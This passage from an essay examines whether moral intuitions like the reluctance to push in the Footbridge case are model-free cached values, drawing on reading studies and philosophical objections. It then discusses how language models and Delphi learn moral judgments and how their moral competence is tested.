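*Rapid Expectation Adaptation during Syntactic Comprehension* (Fine, Jaeger and colleagues, 2013) used sentences such as "The experienced soldiers warned about the dangers conducted the midnight raid." Most readers assume that the soldiers gave the warning. They slow down at "conducted", when it becomes clear that the soldiers received it. This structure is grammatical but rare with a verb like "warned".

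In one experiment with 80 readers, some first read 16 sentences containing this kind of clause, half of them ambiguous, and the others first read 16 unrelated sentences. When both groups then read new sentences of the difficult kind, those with practice slowed down less, but the difference was uncertain (p = 0.08). *A failure to replicate rapid syntactic adaptation in comprehension* (Harrington Stack, James and Watson, 2018) reports an experiment of similar design with 423 readers, which found no significant difference.

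Readers can also improve without learning anything about grammar, because they press a key to reveal each word and get faster at this with practice. Suppose the crucial word takes 400 milliseconds in a difficult sentence and 300 in an easy one. If practice cuts both times by 20%, to 320 and 240, the gap shrinks from 100 to 80. *Learning or Boredom?* lists many kinds of experiment in which people speed up as they get used to the task.

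In *Strong evidence for expectation adaptation during language understanding, not a replication failure*, Jaeger, Burchill and Bushong reanalysed the data from the larger experiment. They argued that it supports the original theory once a model allows for differences between the two designs. They estimated that adaptation cut reading times by more than 50 milliseconds per word over the experiment, but conceded that one of the original conclusions lacks sufficient support.

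Prasad and Linzen (2021), in *Rapid Syntactic Adaptation in Self-Paced Reading*, separated the two explanations in a study of 642 people. Readers did adapt to the rare structure, but this effect was very small compared with the effect of getting used to the task. They estimate that a similar experiment would need about 800 people to detect the adaptation reliably. This result is the most informative because the study was large and its comparison group had practised the same task with other sentences.

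Other findings suggest that this learning is limited. In *Adaptation to syntactic structures in native and non-native sentence comprehension*, Kaan, Futch and colleagues (2018) found that native speakers adapted to only one of two structures. In *Failure to replicate talker-specific syntactic adaptation*, Liu, Burchill and colleagues (2017) could not reproduce earlier evidence that people adapt to the grammar of particular speakers. That team included Jaeger, a defender of the theory. In the three experiments reported in *Convergent probabilistic cues do not trigger syntactic adaptation*, readers didn't overcome their old expectations even when given extra help, such as comprehension questions and coloured type.

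People's grammar therefore seems to change with experience, but slowly, which fits Greene's distinction between flexibility in learning and flexibility in judging. The studies don't test his claim directly, however. The rare structure was already part of English, and the researchers measured reading speed, which could improve while a sentence still sounded wrong. A more direct test would be to teach people a new rule and then have them judge quickly whether sentences that follow it sound right.

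Moral intuitions can also change with experience. Railton suggested that many Americans came to accept same-sex marriage largely through intuition, as relatives, friends and colleagues came out and people felt connected to them. Greene finds this plausible but suspects the case is unusual. Gay people are routinely born into families hostile to gay people, which gives those families experiences that can correct their intuitions, whereas white parents with strong racial prejudices don't unexpectedly have a Black child. A closed moral model could stay wrong for a lifetime because the person never meets the people who would correct it.

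The fear experiment shows that Greene's claim is too strong if it covers every automatic response, but the reading studies make it plausible for complex unconscious knowledge. Some moral intuitions may be like the fear response, and others may depend on complex unconscious knowledge. Someone who hears that Ben's button now controls a breathing machine might immediately feel that pressing it is wrong, because they already know what breathing machines do. People have to set aside much more of what they know to accept a story in which a man's body reliably stops a trolley.

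Greene wonders whether the difference between cached values and models still matters if both produce inflexible intuitions. He keeps the distinction partly because some moral judgments seem to have "the precise signatures of model-free learning". That claim is too strong, since no experiment has shown that quick moral judgments fail both revaluation tests. But the distinction still matters, because even a closed model can respond at once when a result changes in value, and can sometimes predict the results of an act that nobody has tried.

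### Mistakes in explicit models

An explicit model can be wrong or incomplete too. A rat that understood English would keep eating poisoned food until somebody who knew about the poison told it. A person can correct an explicit model only with information they receive and believe.

This openness also lets in false information. In the push example, suppose the speaker may be wrong about the rescue, in which case the push will injure someone. If *p* is the probability that the speaker is right, the push is worth:

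4p − 10(1 − p)

This is positive only if *p* is above about 71%. If the speaker is less reliable than that, a learner that ignores the news will make a better choice than one that believes it. Greene's prosecutor exploits the same weakness. He provokes the jurors' fear, but he also obscures the evidence, which gives them a misleading picture to reason with.

Even an accurate explicit model may not determine the verdict, because the intuition remains. Greene points out that people who think carefully may still combine good and bad inputs and reach a compromise between them. Someone who gave equal weight to an explicit value of +4 and a cached value of −8.93 would value the push at about −2.47 and refrain. To favour pushing, they would have to give the explicit value more than 69% of the weight. Greene thinks people can avoid such compromises if they understand how their intuitions are likely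 to go wrong. Here, they would need to recognise that their aversion came from pushes that injured people and saved nobody.

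## What follows for intuitions as evidence in ethics

Philosophers who reject utilitarianism because of Footbridge treat the reluctance to push as evidence that pushing is wrong. Greene thinks this evidence deserves little weight. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

- The reluctance to push is a cached value, which people formed because violent acts usually turn out badly.
- Cached values mislead people in cases that reverse the usual link between an act and its results.
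- Footbridge reverses that link, because a violent push brings about the best available result.
- The reluctance is therefore poor evidence about whether pushing is wrong in Footbridge.

If Greene's premises are true, the feeling against pushing is no evidence that pushing is wrong, and philosophers have to judge the push on other grounds. Pushing may still be wrong, just as a room may happen to be at 20 degrees when its thermometer is stuck at 20.

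Greene extends the argument to other standard counterexamples, such as Rawls's imagined society in which a majority maximises happiness by enslaving a minority. For slavery to maximise happiness, the typical owner would have to gain more from owning a slave than the slave loses. Greene asks whether anyone would agree to be a slave for half their life in return for owning one during the other half. If nobody would, the imagined society contains something very unlike slavery, and people who condemn it are probably reacting to real slavery.

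Greene also thinks consequentialism is unusually easy to attack in this way. Because it gives a definite verdict on every case, a critic can take any act that feels terrible and stipulate that it has good results. A Kantian can respond to an awkward case by refining the principle. Greene has a point, but a precise theory should also be easier to test, and its defenders can't dismiss an unwelcome verdict as the product of a strange case when the act and its results are ordinary.

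### If the reluctance comes from a model

The premise that the reluctance is a cached value is the least certain of the three, because no experiment has shown that quick moral judgments fail both revaluation tests. Greene points out that the brain circuits behind the reluctance appear to be the same ones that stop a rat from pressing a lever that has given it shocks. But an inborn fear, or a model-based prediction that a man will die, might act through the same circuits.

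An inborn aversion would not hurt the argument much. Greene counts evolution as a slow kind of learning, so he can widen the premise to cover any response shaped by cases in which violence turned out badly. But if the reluctance comes from a causal model that includes the five survivors, even the widened premise is false and the argument fails, because the verdict already reflects the unusual result.

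Greene could then return to his point that unconscious models are inflexible. If the model is closed and can't incorporate the stipulation that the man's body will stop the trolley, the reluctance is again poor evidence about the case as described. But unlike the original argument, this one has to show that people silently judge a more realistic case.

### Whether people accept the stipulations

A 2009 experiment by Greene and his colleagues provides some evidence. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reports that they measured how far participants filled in more realistic assumptions while imagining cases like Footbridge. Participants who did not accept that killing one person was certain to save five tended to judge the act unacceptable. Berker concludes that the participants weren't all responding to the same case. He suspects that they also differed in how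 much they expected the man to resist and endanger the person pushing him.

If people were simply counting lives, though, mild doubt would not justify refusing to push. If the push certainly kills the man and has a probability *p* of saving the five, it saves 5*p* − 1 lives on average, which is positive whenever *p* is above 20%. Someone who thought the push had a 60% chance of working would still expect it to save a net two lives, or 1.7 if they added a 30% chance of falling to their own death. So the doubts must be severe, or they must combine with some other objection to pushing.

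The causation could also run the other way. People who recoil from the push may look for a reason to doubt that it would work, as people look for reasons when they condemn Julie and Mark. Asking people what they assumed would also miss assumptions in an unconscious model. A better test would keep the push the same and make its result easier to believe, for example by replacing the trolley with a light inspection car that a body could plausibly stop. More people should then approve if they had been silently judging a realistic case, but not if they were relying on a cached value for pushing.

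Allman and Woodward use an imaginary case about torture to raise a more general problem. A captured terrorist knows where a bomb is and will reveal the location only under torture, and nobody will ever use torture again where it isn't justified. They argue that in reality torture is an unreliable way to get the truth, and governments that permit it use it widely. A reader's feeling about the imaginary case may carry over from real ones, and then the philosopher might as well have discussed real torture. Or the stipulations may change the feeling, but then it no longer comes from the kind of experience that gave us a reason to trust it.

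The second half of this dilemma is too strong if some intuitions are model-based. Such intuitions can draw on relevant experience even when nobody has met the exact situation, as in the darkroom case. The dilemma is a stronger objection when a case stipulates something that contradicts what people have learned, such as that officials will never misuse a power.

It also applies to Kamm's method of comparing cases that differ in only one respect. Singer had argued that letting a child starve overseas to save $500 is as bad as letting a child drown nearby to save a $500 suit. Kamm replied that these cases differ in many ways besides distance. She compares children drowning nearby with children drowning far away. In both cases, she can save them by spending money, and other possible rescuers do nothing. She feels a stronger duty to the nearby children, and takes this to suggest that distance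 itself matters. Allman and Woodward answer that even if you try to vary only the distance, your reactions to ordinary emergencies can still influence the result. In ordinary life, someone standing beside a pond is often the only person who can help.

### Berker's objection

Selim Berker thinks that arguments like Greene's rest on moral premises and that the neuroscience adds almost nothing. He was responding to work by Greene and Singer that predates Greene's explanation of the reluctance as a cached value. Berker first rejects three quick arguments against deontological intuitions. The first is that they are emotional, but someone would have to show that emotion is a worse guide than reasoning. The second is that they evolved, but consequentialist intuitions presumably evolved too. The third is that they are crude mental shortcuts, but nobody can dismiss them on that ground without already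 knowing which moral verdicts are correct.

He finds a better argument in their work. It holds that deontological intuitions respond to how close and personal a harm is, that these features make no moral difference, and that we should therefore distrust the intuitions. But the claim that these features make no moral difference is itself a moral intuition, and anyone who accepts it can discount the deontological intuitions without evidence from brain scans. A deontologist can likewise object that consequentialist intuitions overlook something important, such as the fact that a benefit to one person doesn't compensate another for a loss.

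Berker adds that nobody has accurately described what the deontological verdicts respond to. In a case of Kamm's, a trolley threatens five people sitting on a giant turntable. Pushing the turntable swings them out of the way but crushes a bystander. Kamm judges this permissible, although it counts as a personal harm under Greene's early criteria, as Footbridge does. Greene conceded that those criteria were wrong. Until someone finds the right description, we can't say that the verdicts respond to something irrelevant.

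Berker thinks neuroscience can still help in the way a mathematician helps a friend by suggesting a theorem to try. The suggestion may lead to a proof, but the proof doesn't depend on who suggested the theorem. *Does Neuroscience Undermine Deontological Moral Theory?* likewise denies that brain scans and related studies give Greene strong evidence against deontology.

In a set of notes written in reply, Greene refers readers to a 2014 article, *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. In later work, he calls for "double-wide" reflective equilibrium, in which people weigh their principles and judgments together with what they know about the mental processes behind them. Under this method, a person who learns that a judgment came from a poorly suited process has a reason to give it less weight, even before deciding which features of the case matter morally.

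The argument about cached values fits this method better than Greene's older arguments did. It doesn't assume that physical force is morally irrelevant, and its conclusion depends on a psychological premise about learning that could turn out to be false. Brain scans matter less, because behavioral revaluation tests could show whether the reluctance is a cached value.

But Berker's objection still applies to the claim that cached values "mislead" people in cases like Footbridge. Pushing the man in Footbridge does more good than harm, unlike most pushing, but a deontologist will say that it still wrongs him. Greene can reply that the feeling against pushing formed in response to injuries and punishments, so it would be a coincidence if it also tracked a duty that holds regardless of results. The deontologist can answer that parents punish children for pushing because it wrongs the other child,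 so the punishments tracked the duty all along. Everyday violence usually both does harm and violates a duty, so the history of rewards and punishments can't show which of the two the feeling tracks. Greene needs a moral premise to decide between them, though a less substantial one than Berker's criticism of the older arguments would suggest.

### Intuition in real situations

Allman and Woodward defend intuition while largely accepting Greene's advice about strange cases. They start from the ability to anticipate what other people will do and how they will feel, which almost every moral theory values. The philosopher Bernard Williams imagined a captain who is about to kill twenty villagers and offers to spare the rest if Jim, a traveller, shoots one. In the example, Jim knows that the captain will keep his word, but a real person in his position would wonder whether a man willing to murder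 twenty people keeps promises, why he wants a stranger involved, and whether he will return the next week to kill more.

Allman and Woodward argue that conscious thought can handle only a few such questions at once, while intuition can combine many. They cite a gambling experiment in which people choose cards from several decks, some of which lose money over time. Before they can say what is wrong with a losing deck, most people begin to sweat when they reach for it. People with damage to the orbitofrontal cortex don't show this response and keep choosing the losing decks for much longer.

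Their most striking moral example is a patient who suffered damage to the front of her brain early in life. She watched a concentration camp survivor describe how he and two other boys had promised to stay together. One boy began to limp, and soldiers shot him while his friends, too frightened to protest, did nothing. Most people name guilt and shame among the three emotions the survivor would feel most strongly, but the patient named neither. She rated the boys' conduct as somewhat right, because otherwise three people might have died instead of one. One patient can't establish a general rule, but her case shows how someone can count lives correctly and still miss other things that matter.

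On this account, an intuition gives people a reason to look for something they have overlooked, but not to assume that they will find it. Intuitions are most useful as evidence when they come from experience of similar events, so Allman and Woodward would trust the intuitions of people who have survived torture, or studied it closely, over those of people who have only imagined a ticking-bomb case. They add that this view does not commit them to consequentialism, since deontologists also need to know what people intend and what will humiliate them.

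In *How Neuroscience Can Vindicate Moral Intuition*, Freiman (2015) grants, for the sake of argument, that utilitarian reasoning is the best way to find the correct moral standard. He then argues that people who accept that standard should often follow their intuitions when deciding what to do, even in some modern settings that might seem too unfamiliar for intuition.

His main example is a taxi driver whose passenger runs off without paying. Recovering a $20 fare may take hours at a police station, and one driver's effort won't noticeably change what passengers expect. A driver who wants to do the most good should therefore forget the fare and use the time to help someone. But if every driver reasons this way, passengers will learn that they can leave without paying. Drivers who get angry and pursue the cheat anyway protect a system that benefits everyone.

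Drivers could adopt a rule of always pursuing cheats because the rule has good results. Freiman thinks this is unstable, because on any particular evening the same concern for good results is a reason to break the rule. He concludes that in cases like this, people must believe their intuitions are correct, not just useful. On his view, utilitarianism is partly self-effacing, meaning its aims are better achieved if people don't use it to guide their decisions. Freiman may overstate how hard it is to follow a useful rule. Many drivers wait at a red light on an empty road without believing that crossing would be wrong in itself.

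This argument supports acting on intuitions but not using them as evidence. A belief can have good effects whether or not it is true, so Freiman gives deontologists no reason to cite Footbridge against utilitarians. But his argument raises a practical difficulty for Greene. A taxi driver who learned to discount her anger as the product of past conditioning might stop pursuing cheats, even though pursuing them was part of what made the intuition useful.

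### Expertise without an answer key

Kahneman and Klein hold that intuition is trustworthy when the environment is regular and the person has had a chance to learn its regularities. Both conditions hold for the experienced nurse who noticed the sick baby. The signs of infection are much the same from one baby to the next, and Allman and Woodward explain that such nurses learn from independent tests that show whether a baby they worried about was really ill.

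Many everyday moral judgments come close to meeting these conditions. Most adults have seen hundreds of people react to jokes, for example, so they have had a good chance to learn which jokes will humiliate a colleague. Greene also trusts intuition in what he calls "Me vs. Us" problems, where someone is tempted to put their own interests ahead of the group's. The footbridge case fails the second condition, because nobody has had the chance to make such choices repeatedly and compare the results.

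Public controversies such as abortion fail for a different reason. The feedback mostly rewards people for agreeing with their own side. Greene argues that when moral intuitions conflict, they must be wrong at least half the time, but that holds only if the two sides are equally large. If 70% of people find a policy acceptable and 30% find it unacceptable, at least 30% are wrong, since the majority could be right. Even so, such conflicts show that a strong feeling doesn't guarantee a correct verdict.

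The larger problem is that moral judgments have no counterpart to the nurse's tests. Suppose a man breaks a promise to a dying friend in order to give the money to a hospital, and feels that he has done wrong. No later test will show whether he was right to feel this way. He may get praise, blame or a bad conscience, but each of these depends on moral opinions that could be mistaken too.

As Berker notes, researchers can call a shortcut in logic or probability unreliable because they usually know the right answers, but in ethics people dispute what the right answers are. So critics can't count how often moral intuitions go wrong, and defenders can't show that experience has made someone's verdicts more accurate.

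People can still check part of an intuition. Suppose a manager feels that it would be wrong to read out an employee's apology in a meeting, partly because she expects it to humiliate him. She could ask him whether it would, or watch what happens when other managers do it. If her predictions are usually right, she has good reason to trust the factual part of her intuition. But their accuracy doesn't show how much humiliation matters compared with, say, reassuring the rest of the team.

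### From model-based thinking to consequentialism

Greene also has a positive argument for consequentialism. He thinks people arrive at it when they apply model-based thinking to morality at the level of first principles, since both are ways of judging acts by their results. In his view, deontologists and virtue theorists prefer model-free thinking at this level.

Greene illustrates the contrast with three rats that have learned to press a lever for food and keep pressing after they are full. One claims to press from duty and tries to derive that duty from pure reason. Another defends pressing as a matter of virtue. The third notices that pressing does nobody any good and stops, although she still feels uneasy about it. He describes them as rodent versions of Kant, Aristotle and Mill.

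The joke works because pressing the lever had no point except to get food. Calling the refusal to kill in Footbridge equally pointless assumes that refusing to kill matters only because killing usually has bad results, which deontologists deny.

Greene anticipates the objection that utilitarians rely on intuitions too, such as that it is better for more people to be happy. He replies with a distinction from the nineteenth-century utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who separated "perceptual" intuitions about particular acts, "dogmatic" intuitions about kinds of act, and "philosophical" intuitions about very general claims of value. Greene thinks model-free learning produces only the perceptual and dogmatic ones. The claim that happiness is good isn't tied to any act, so it doesn't depend on how an act turned out in the past.

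That makes the claim less vulnerable to one kind of error, but not necessarily true. Allman and Woodward suspect that intuitions about general principles depend less on experience and more on the kind of processing used in logic and mathematics. If so, these intuitions avoid errors from unrepresentative experience but also lose the benefit of learning from good experience. Deontologists have general intuitions of their own, for instance that nobody should treat another person merely as a tool.

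The main problem is that a model-based agent can value many things besides well-being. The state of the world after a push includes the fact that the bystander used a man's body to stop a trolley. Suppose an agent predicts results with a causal model and values them by this rule:

V = lives saved − lives lost − K

Here K is a penalty for deliberately harming someone as a means. If K is 10, pushing in Footbridge is worth 5 − 1 − 10 = −6, so the agent refrains. In Switch the harm is a side effect and the penalty doesn't apply, so pulling the lever is worth 5 − 1 = 4, and the agent pulls it. These are the usual verdicts, and the agent reached both by looking ahead.

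The agent would also pass both revaluation tests. If it learned that the man would land unhurt and still stop the trolley, its model would no longer predict harm, and the value of pushing would rise at once to 5. If the push would save a thousand people, its value would be 1,000 − 1 − 10 = 989, and the agent would push. An agent with an unlimited penalty would never push, however many people it could save. Another agent could give similar weight to having kept its promises.

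Greene might reply that such an agent is still a consequentialist because it judges acts by their results. On that broad definition, model-based thinking does lead to consequentialism, but to a kind that may forbid pushing the man in Footbridge and so doesn't support utilitarianism. If Greene instead excludes an agent's own conduct from the results, he adds a moral premise that the definition of model-based evaluation doesn't require.

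To match most deontological theories, the penalty must also apply specifically to the agent's own conduct. Suppose a murderer is about to kill the five workers, and a bystander can stop him only by killing someone else. An agent that minimized killings would kill one to prevent five. Most deontologists would not, because they think each person has a special responsibility not to kill. A model-based agent can meet this requirement, since it can represent who did what and assign values accordingly.

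Consequentialist judgments can come from habit too. Greene accepts that consequentialists should usually rely on good habits, because calculating each time would often lead to worse outcomes. A person who has been praised for years for saving the larger number could also learn to favour doing so without looking ahead.

Greene's one remaining strong reply is that if the agent sets K at 10 only because pushing feels terrible, the model has just copied the cached value, along with any mistake in it. A deontologist therefore needs a reason for the penalty that doesn't depend entirely on feelings about cases like Footbridge, and a utilitarian also needs a reason for setting the penalty at zero.

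### Evaluating people as well as acts

Railton thinks people learn to evaluate each other as well as acts. His students distrusted someone who would push the man off the footbridge, which suggests that the reluctance to push is partly a judgment about the kind of person who could do it. If so, philosophers may have been using this reluctance as evidence for the wrong claim. It could be weak evidence that pushing is wrong and better evidence about what a decent person would find hard to do.

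Moral theories have to account for both acts and character. Virtue theorists put character at the centre of ethics, and utilitarians have reasons to care about it too, since a society whose members push each other without hesitation would probably be dangerous. But an act can be right even when it reflects badly on the person who does it, so a judgment about character would count against a utilitarian theory only if the theory implied something false about character.

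### Weighing an intuition of unknown origin

Suppose Leila is using reflective equilibrium to decide whether utilitarianism is correct. She feels strongly that pushing the man in Footbridge is wrong, and nobody can tell her where the feeling comes from. She can still ask how likely she would be to have the feeling if pushing him were wrong, and how likely if pushing him were permissible. The feeling is evidence only to the extent that these probabilities differ.

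She thinks there is a 50% chance that it is a cached value, a 30% chance that it comes from a closed model that is silently judging a real bridge, and a 20% chance that it comes from a process that takes in the case as described and tends to get such cases right. In the first two situations, she would have the feeling 90% of the time whether or not pushing was wrong. In the third, she would have it 90% of the time if pushing was wrong and 30% of the time if it was permissible. Overall, her chance of having the feeling if pushing is permissible is:

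0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78

If pushing is wrong, Leila's chance of having the feeling is 0.9. If she initially thought both possibilities equally likely, her confidence that pushing is wrong should rise to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.78), or about 54%. If she had known that the feeling came from the reliable process, it would have risen to 75%. These numbers are guesses, and the 30% depends on a moral view about which verdicts are correct, so Berker's objection applies here too. But they show why she shouldn't ignore the feeling completely or treat it as a refutation of utilitarianism.

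She can learn more by changing the case. If the feeling stays just as strong when the push would save five hundred people, or when a body could easily stop the trolley, it is probably not responding to the predicted result. She might then lower the probability that the feeling came from the reliable process to 5%, which would leave her confidence at 51%. If the feeling weakens sharply, she might raise that probability to 60%, which would bring her confidence to about 63%. She should react quickly to each version, because her conscious opinions could easily influence the results. An unchanging feeling might also reflect a firm commitment never to use people as means, so she should check whether it weakens in Loop, where the victim's body also stops the trolley.

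If Leila's horror at Nozick's monster and at the slave society comes from the same cached values for violence and cruelty as her original intuition, it adds little further evidence, because all three reactions could share the same error. She would learn more from a different kind of evidence, such as a general argument against using people as means, or the judgments of people who have actually had to decide whether to sacrifice some lives to save others.

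She should also ask whether her feeling is about the act of pushing or the person who pushes. If she imagines a gust of wind blowing the man onto the track and is relieved that the five survive, she evidently doesn't think it is better for the five to die. Her objection is to someone causing his death, and she can look for a principle that explains this objection or decide that it concerns that person's character.

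For now, she might keep utilitarianism as a serious candidate and count her Footbridge verdict as a small point against it. On a real bridge, she should give the same feeling far more weight, because she couldn't be sure the man's body would stop the trolley, and her experience of how violence usually ends would be relevant again.

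## Machines that learn moral judgments

Nobody can trace Leila's feeling about Footbridge back to the experiences that produced it. A computer program that judges moral cases is easier to study. Researchers choose its training data and feedback, can give it the same case a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can examine and change its internal workings.

The definition of a moral intuition refers to awareness, so it is hard to apply to programs. The nearest counterpart is a bare verdict, which a program gives without first writing out any reasoning.

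### Training on human approval

A language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of text, then usually train it further with reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers more often.

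A reward model commonly applies the softmax function to two answers' scores to estimate the probability that a rater prefers the first. Suppose a father asks whether he may read his daughter's diary. Answer A explains why he shouldn't, and answer B tells him to go ahead. If 80% of raters prefer A, training pushes the gap between the scores towards 1.39, and a language model trained on these scores becomes more likely to give answers like A.

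Written principles can replace many of the human ratings. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in Constitutional AI. A language model drafts answers, criticises them against a list of principles and revises them, and developers train it on the revisions. The model then writes new answers, and judgments of how well these follow the principles provide the data for the reward model.

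This training is model-free because the feedback is only a score for the answer. The training algorithm doesn't predict what will happen to the father and daughter if he follows the advice. The reward model predicts only what raters will like. Levine and colleagues compare the method to following precedent, in which a system finds the most similar case already judged and gives the same verdict. That is close to applying a cached value to similar cases.

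But a network trained by model-free reward can still choose as a planner would, as Wang and colleagues' network did. A language model has already learned to predict stories, court reports and physics textbooks, and representing cause and effect would help it do that. Training it on approval might then teach it to associate approval with certain kinds of wording, or to use what it already represents about people and consequences.

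### A network that learned to plan

The best evidence that model-free training can produce planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that learned the game through 250 million moves of model-free training. It had no built-in model of the game, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move. Since elaborate rules of thumb might also produce this behaviour, the researchers looked inside the network.

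They counted the network as planning only if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. To find the plans, they trained simple classifiers on the network's internal activity. For each square, the classifiers predicted whether the network would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. These classifiers did far better than ones given only the board.

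Together, these predictions traced routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the network stand still for five moves, the routes became more accurate. It also planned in puzzles where walls appeared or disappeared, which is similar to a transition revaluation test.

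Bush and colleagues edited the plans they could read in the network to test whether those plans affected its behaviour. They built 200 puzzles in which the network could walk to the boxes by a short route or a long one. They changed its internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. The network took the long route and solved the puzzle in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they edited. Random edits of similar size had this effect in 28% to 34% of cases. In another 200 puzzles, they edited the planned route of a box, which worked in 56% to 81% of cases, against 4% to 32% for random edits.

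These edits provide much stronger evidence than behaviour alone. However, Sokoban has fixed rules, and the player can see the whole board. The network's internal layout also matched the grid square by square, which made its plans easier to find. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a second game and in another kind of network, but they leave open whether an ordinary network can learn to plan in an ordinary environment.

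### What a general agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of its environment, however it was trained.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of moving between states never change. Each of the agent's goals can contain up to *n* steps, such as reaching one place and then another. For each goal, the agent must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent, where δ is its failure rate.

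The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose that pressing a button lights a lamp 70% of the time. The agent has to press it ten times, and its first move commits it to one of two goals: the lamp lights at most *k* times, or it lights more than *k* times. The second goal is more likely to succeed when *k* is 6 (65%), and the first is more likely to succeed when *k* is 7 (62%). A good agent therefore switches its first move when *k* goes from 6 to 7, and an observer who sees only these first moves can work out that the lamp lights about 70% of the time.

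If P is the true probability that an act leads to a result, and P̂ is the observer's estimate, then:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a probability of 0.5 and a failure rate of 10%, the error is at most 0.25 for an agent that can handle ten steps and at most 0.02 for one that can handle a thousand.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment. This brings the theorem closer to covering language models, which usually choose their words partly at random. The version for random choice holds only when the failure rate is below 50%, and it gives a less accurate estimate.

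The theorem still supports few conclusions about moral verdicts. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent can perform perfectly on immediate goals without having learned any of the probabilities. A system that only has to label an act wrong or acceptable has such a goal, because the rating follows directly from its answer. A system that carries out long tasks for people is closer to the agent in the theorem. Even then, Richens and colleagues point out, the theorem shows only that the agent's choices contain a model, not that the agent uses it to plan.

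They also argue that pursuing new goals takes less causal knowledge than coping with a changed environment. Suppose a fire alarm and a sprinkler always come on together. An agent can predict both without knowing whether the alarm triggers the sprinkler, but it needs to know this if somebody disconnects the alarm. Moral cases often depend on a change like this.

### Delphi

Delphi was an early attempt to teach a network moral judgments directly. The Allen Institute for AI put it online in October 2021, alongside the paper *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021). The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that the researchers trained a language model on 1.7 million judgments by American crowdworkers about everyday situations. On situations held out of training, the model matched the crowdworkers' verdict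 92.8% of the time. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, matched it 79.5% of the time.

Delphi reached 86.9% after training on a thousandth of the examples. Much of its skill probably came from earlier training on text and common-sense questions, so it wasn't just looking up stored verdicts.

Delphi called killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. These verdicts may depend on the results of the act, but they may also depend on phrases like "save a child", since people approve of most things done to save a child. A better test would be to ask Delphi about killing a bear to save a child who is watching the bear on television. The question still contains "save a child", but the killing would save nobody.

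Visitors to the website soon found absurd and offensive verdicts. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that Delphi called spending $15 on Christmas presents for one's children reasonable, $15,000 okay, $15 million okay and $15 billion wasteful. The verdicts are in a sensible order, and only the point at which spending becomes wasteful is strange. The size of the sum seems to have affected Delphi's verdicts, but too little.

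Delphi's agreement with people can't show how it reached its verdicts. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) makes a similar point about moral theories. A utilitarian and a deontologist will both say that killing four people is worse than killing one, so a system that gives the same answer could be following either theory, or neither.

### Tests of current language models

In *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence. Performance means producing morally appropriate answers, while competence means producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. Their main worry, which they call the facsimile problem, is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. A language model's training data may include Footbridge and hundreds of discussions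 of it, so giving the usual verdict on that case is very weak evidence of competence.

They recommend new cases in which researchers vary some details that matter and others that don't. In an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, gives the example of lying to a spouse. It matters whether the lie protects a surprise party, but not whether it is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.

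The evidence so far is mixed. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) found that language models generally did better than non-experts on standard moral stories, which highlight the relevant facts. But when the researchers hid the relevant facts among irrelevant ones in new stories, several models did worse than people. This suggests that the models' success depended partly on how the standard stories present the facts. The models may also have trouble picking out relevant facts, which is a different skill from tracing their consequences.

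Models can also be sensitive to the form of a question. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question when asked to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* likewise describes models as inconsistent in moral dilemmas, even after training meant to align them with certain values. These results show that wording has an effect, but the same model might also respond strongly to causal facts. People's verdicts also shift with the wording of a question, which doesn't mean that people lack causal models.

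Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* is more favourable, arguing that the best models almost always answer a moral question more sensibly than most people would, and that their handling of millions of sensitive requests is evidence of skill. This is a reasonable claim about performance, and a system that performs well on so many new requests can't rely only on memorised cases. But good performance doesn't show which facts the answers depend on. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that evaluations put too much weight on correct verdicts and too little on the quality of the reasoning.

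### Four versions of one case

A small test can separate the effect of causal facts from the effect of wording. In the test's story, a caretaker named Omar turns on fan 3 in the cellar of a block of flats every morning. He knows all the facts and could easily leave the fan off.

| Version | The facts |
|---|---|
| Base | Fan 3 blows coffee-scented air from the café into Ruth's flat, and fan 4 blows fumes from the garage over the roof. The smell of coffee cheers Ruth up, and the smell of paint makes her ill. |
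| Result revalued | The fans work as before. The smell of paint cheers Ruth up, and the smell of coffee makes her ill. |
| Link changed | Fan 3 blows fumes from the garage into Ruth's flat, and fan 4 blows coffee-scented air from the café over the roof. Ruth's tastes are as in the base version. |
| Reworded | The facts are the same as in the base version, but in a different order, with different names and a different form of question. |

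The first three versions, written out in full, contain the same phrases in different arrangements. A system that only adds up the good and bad associations of words should therefore judge all three alike. A system with a single cached value for turning on a fan, a normally harmless act, should also judge them alike.

| System | Base | Result revalued | Link changed | Reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
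| Cached values | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, unless the value depends on wording |
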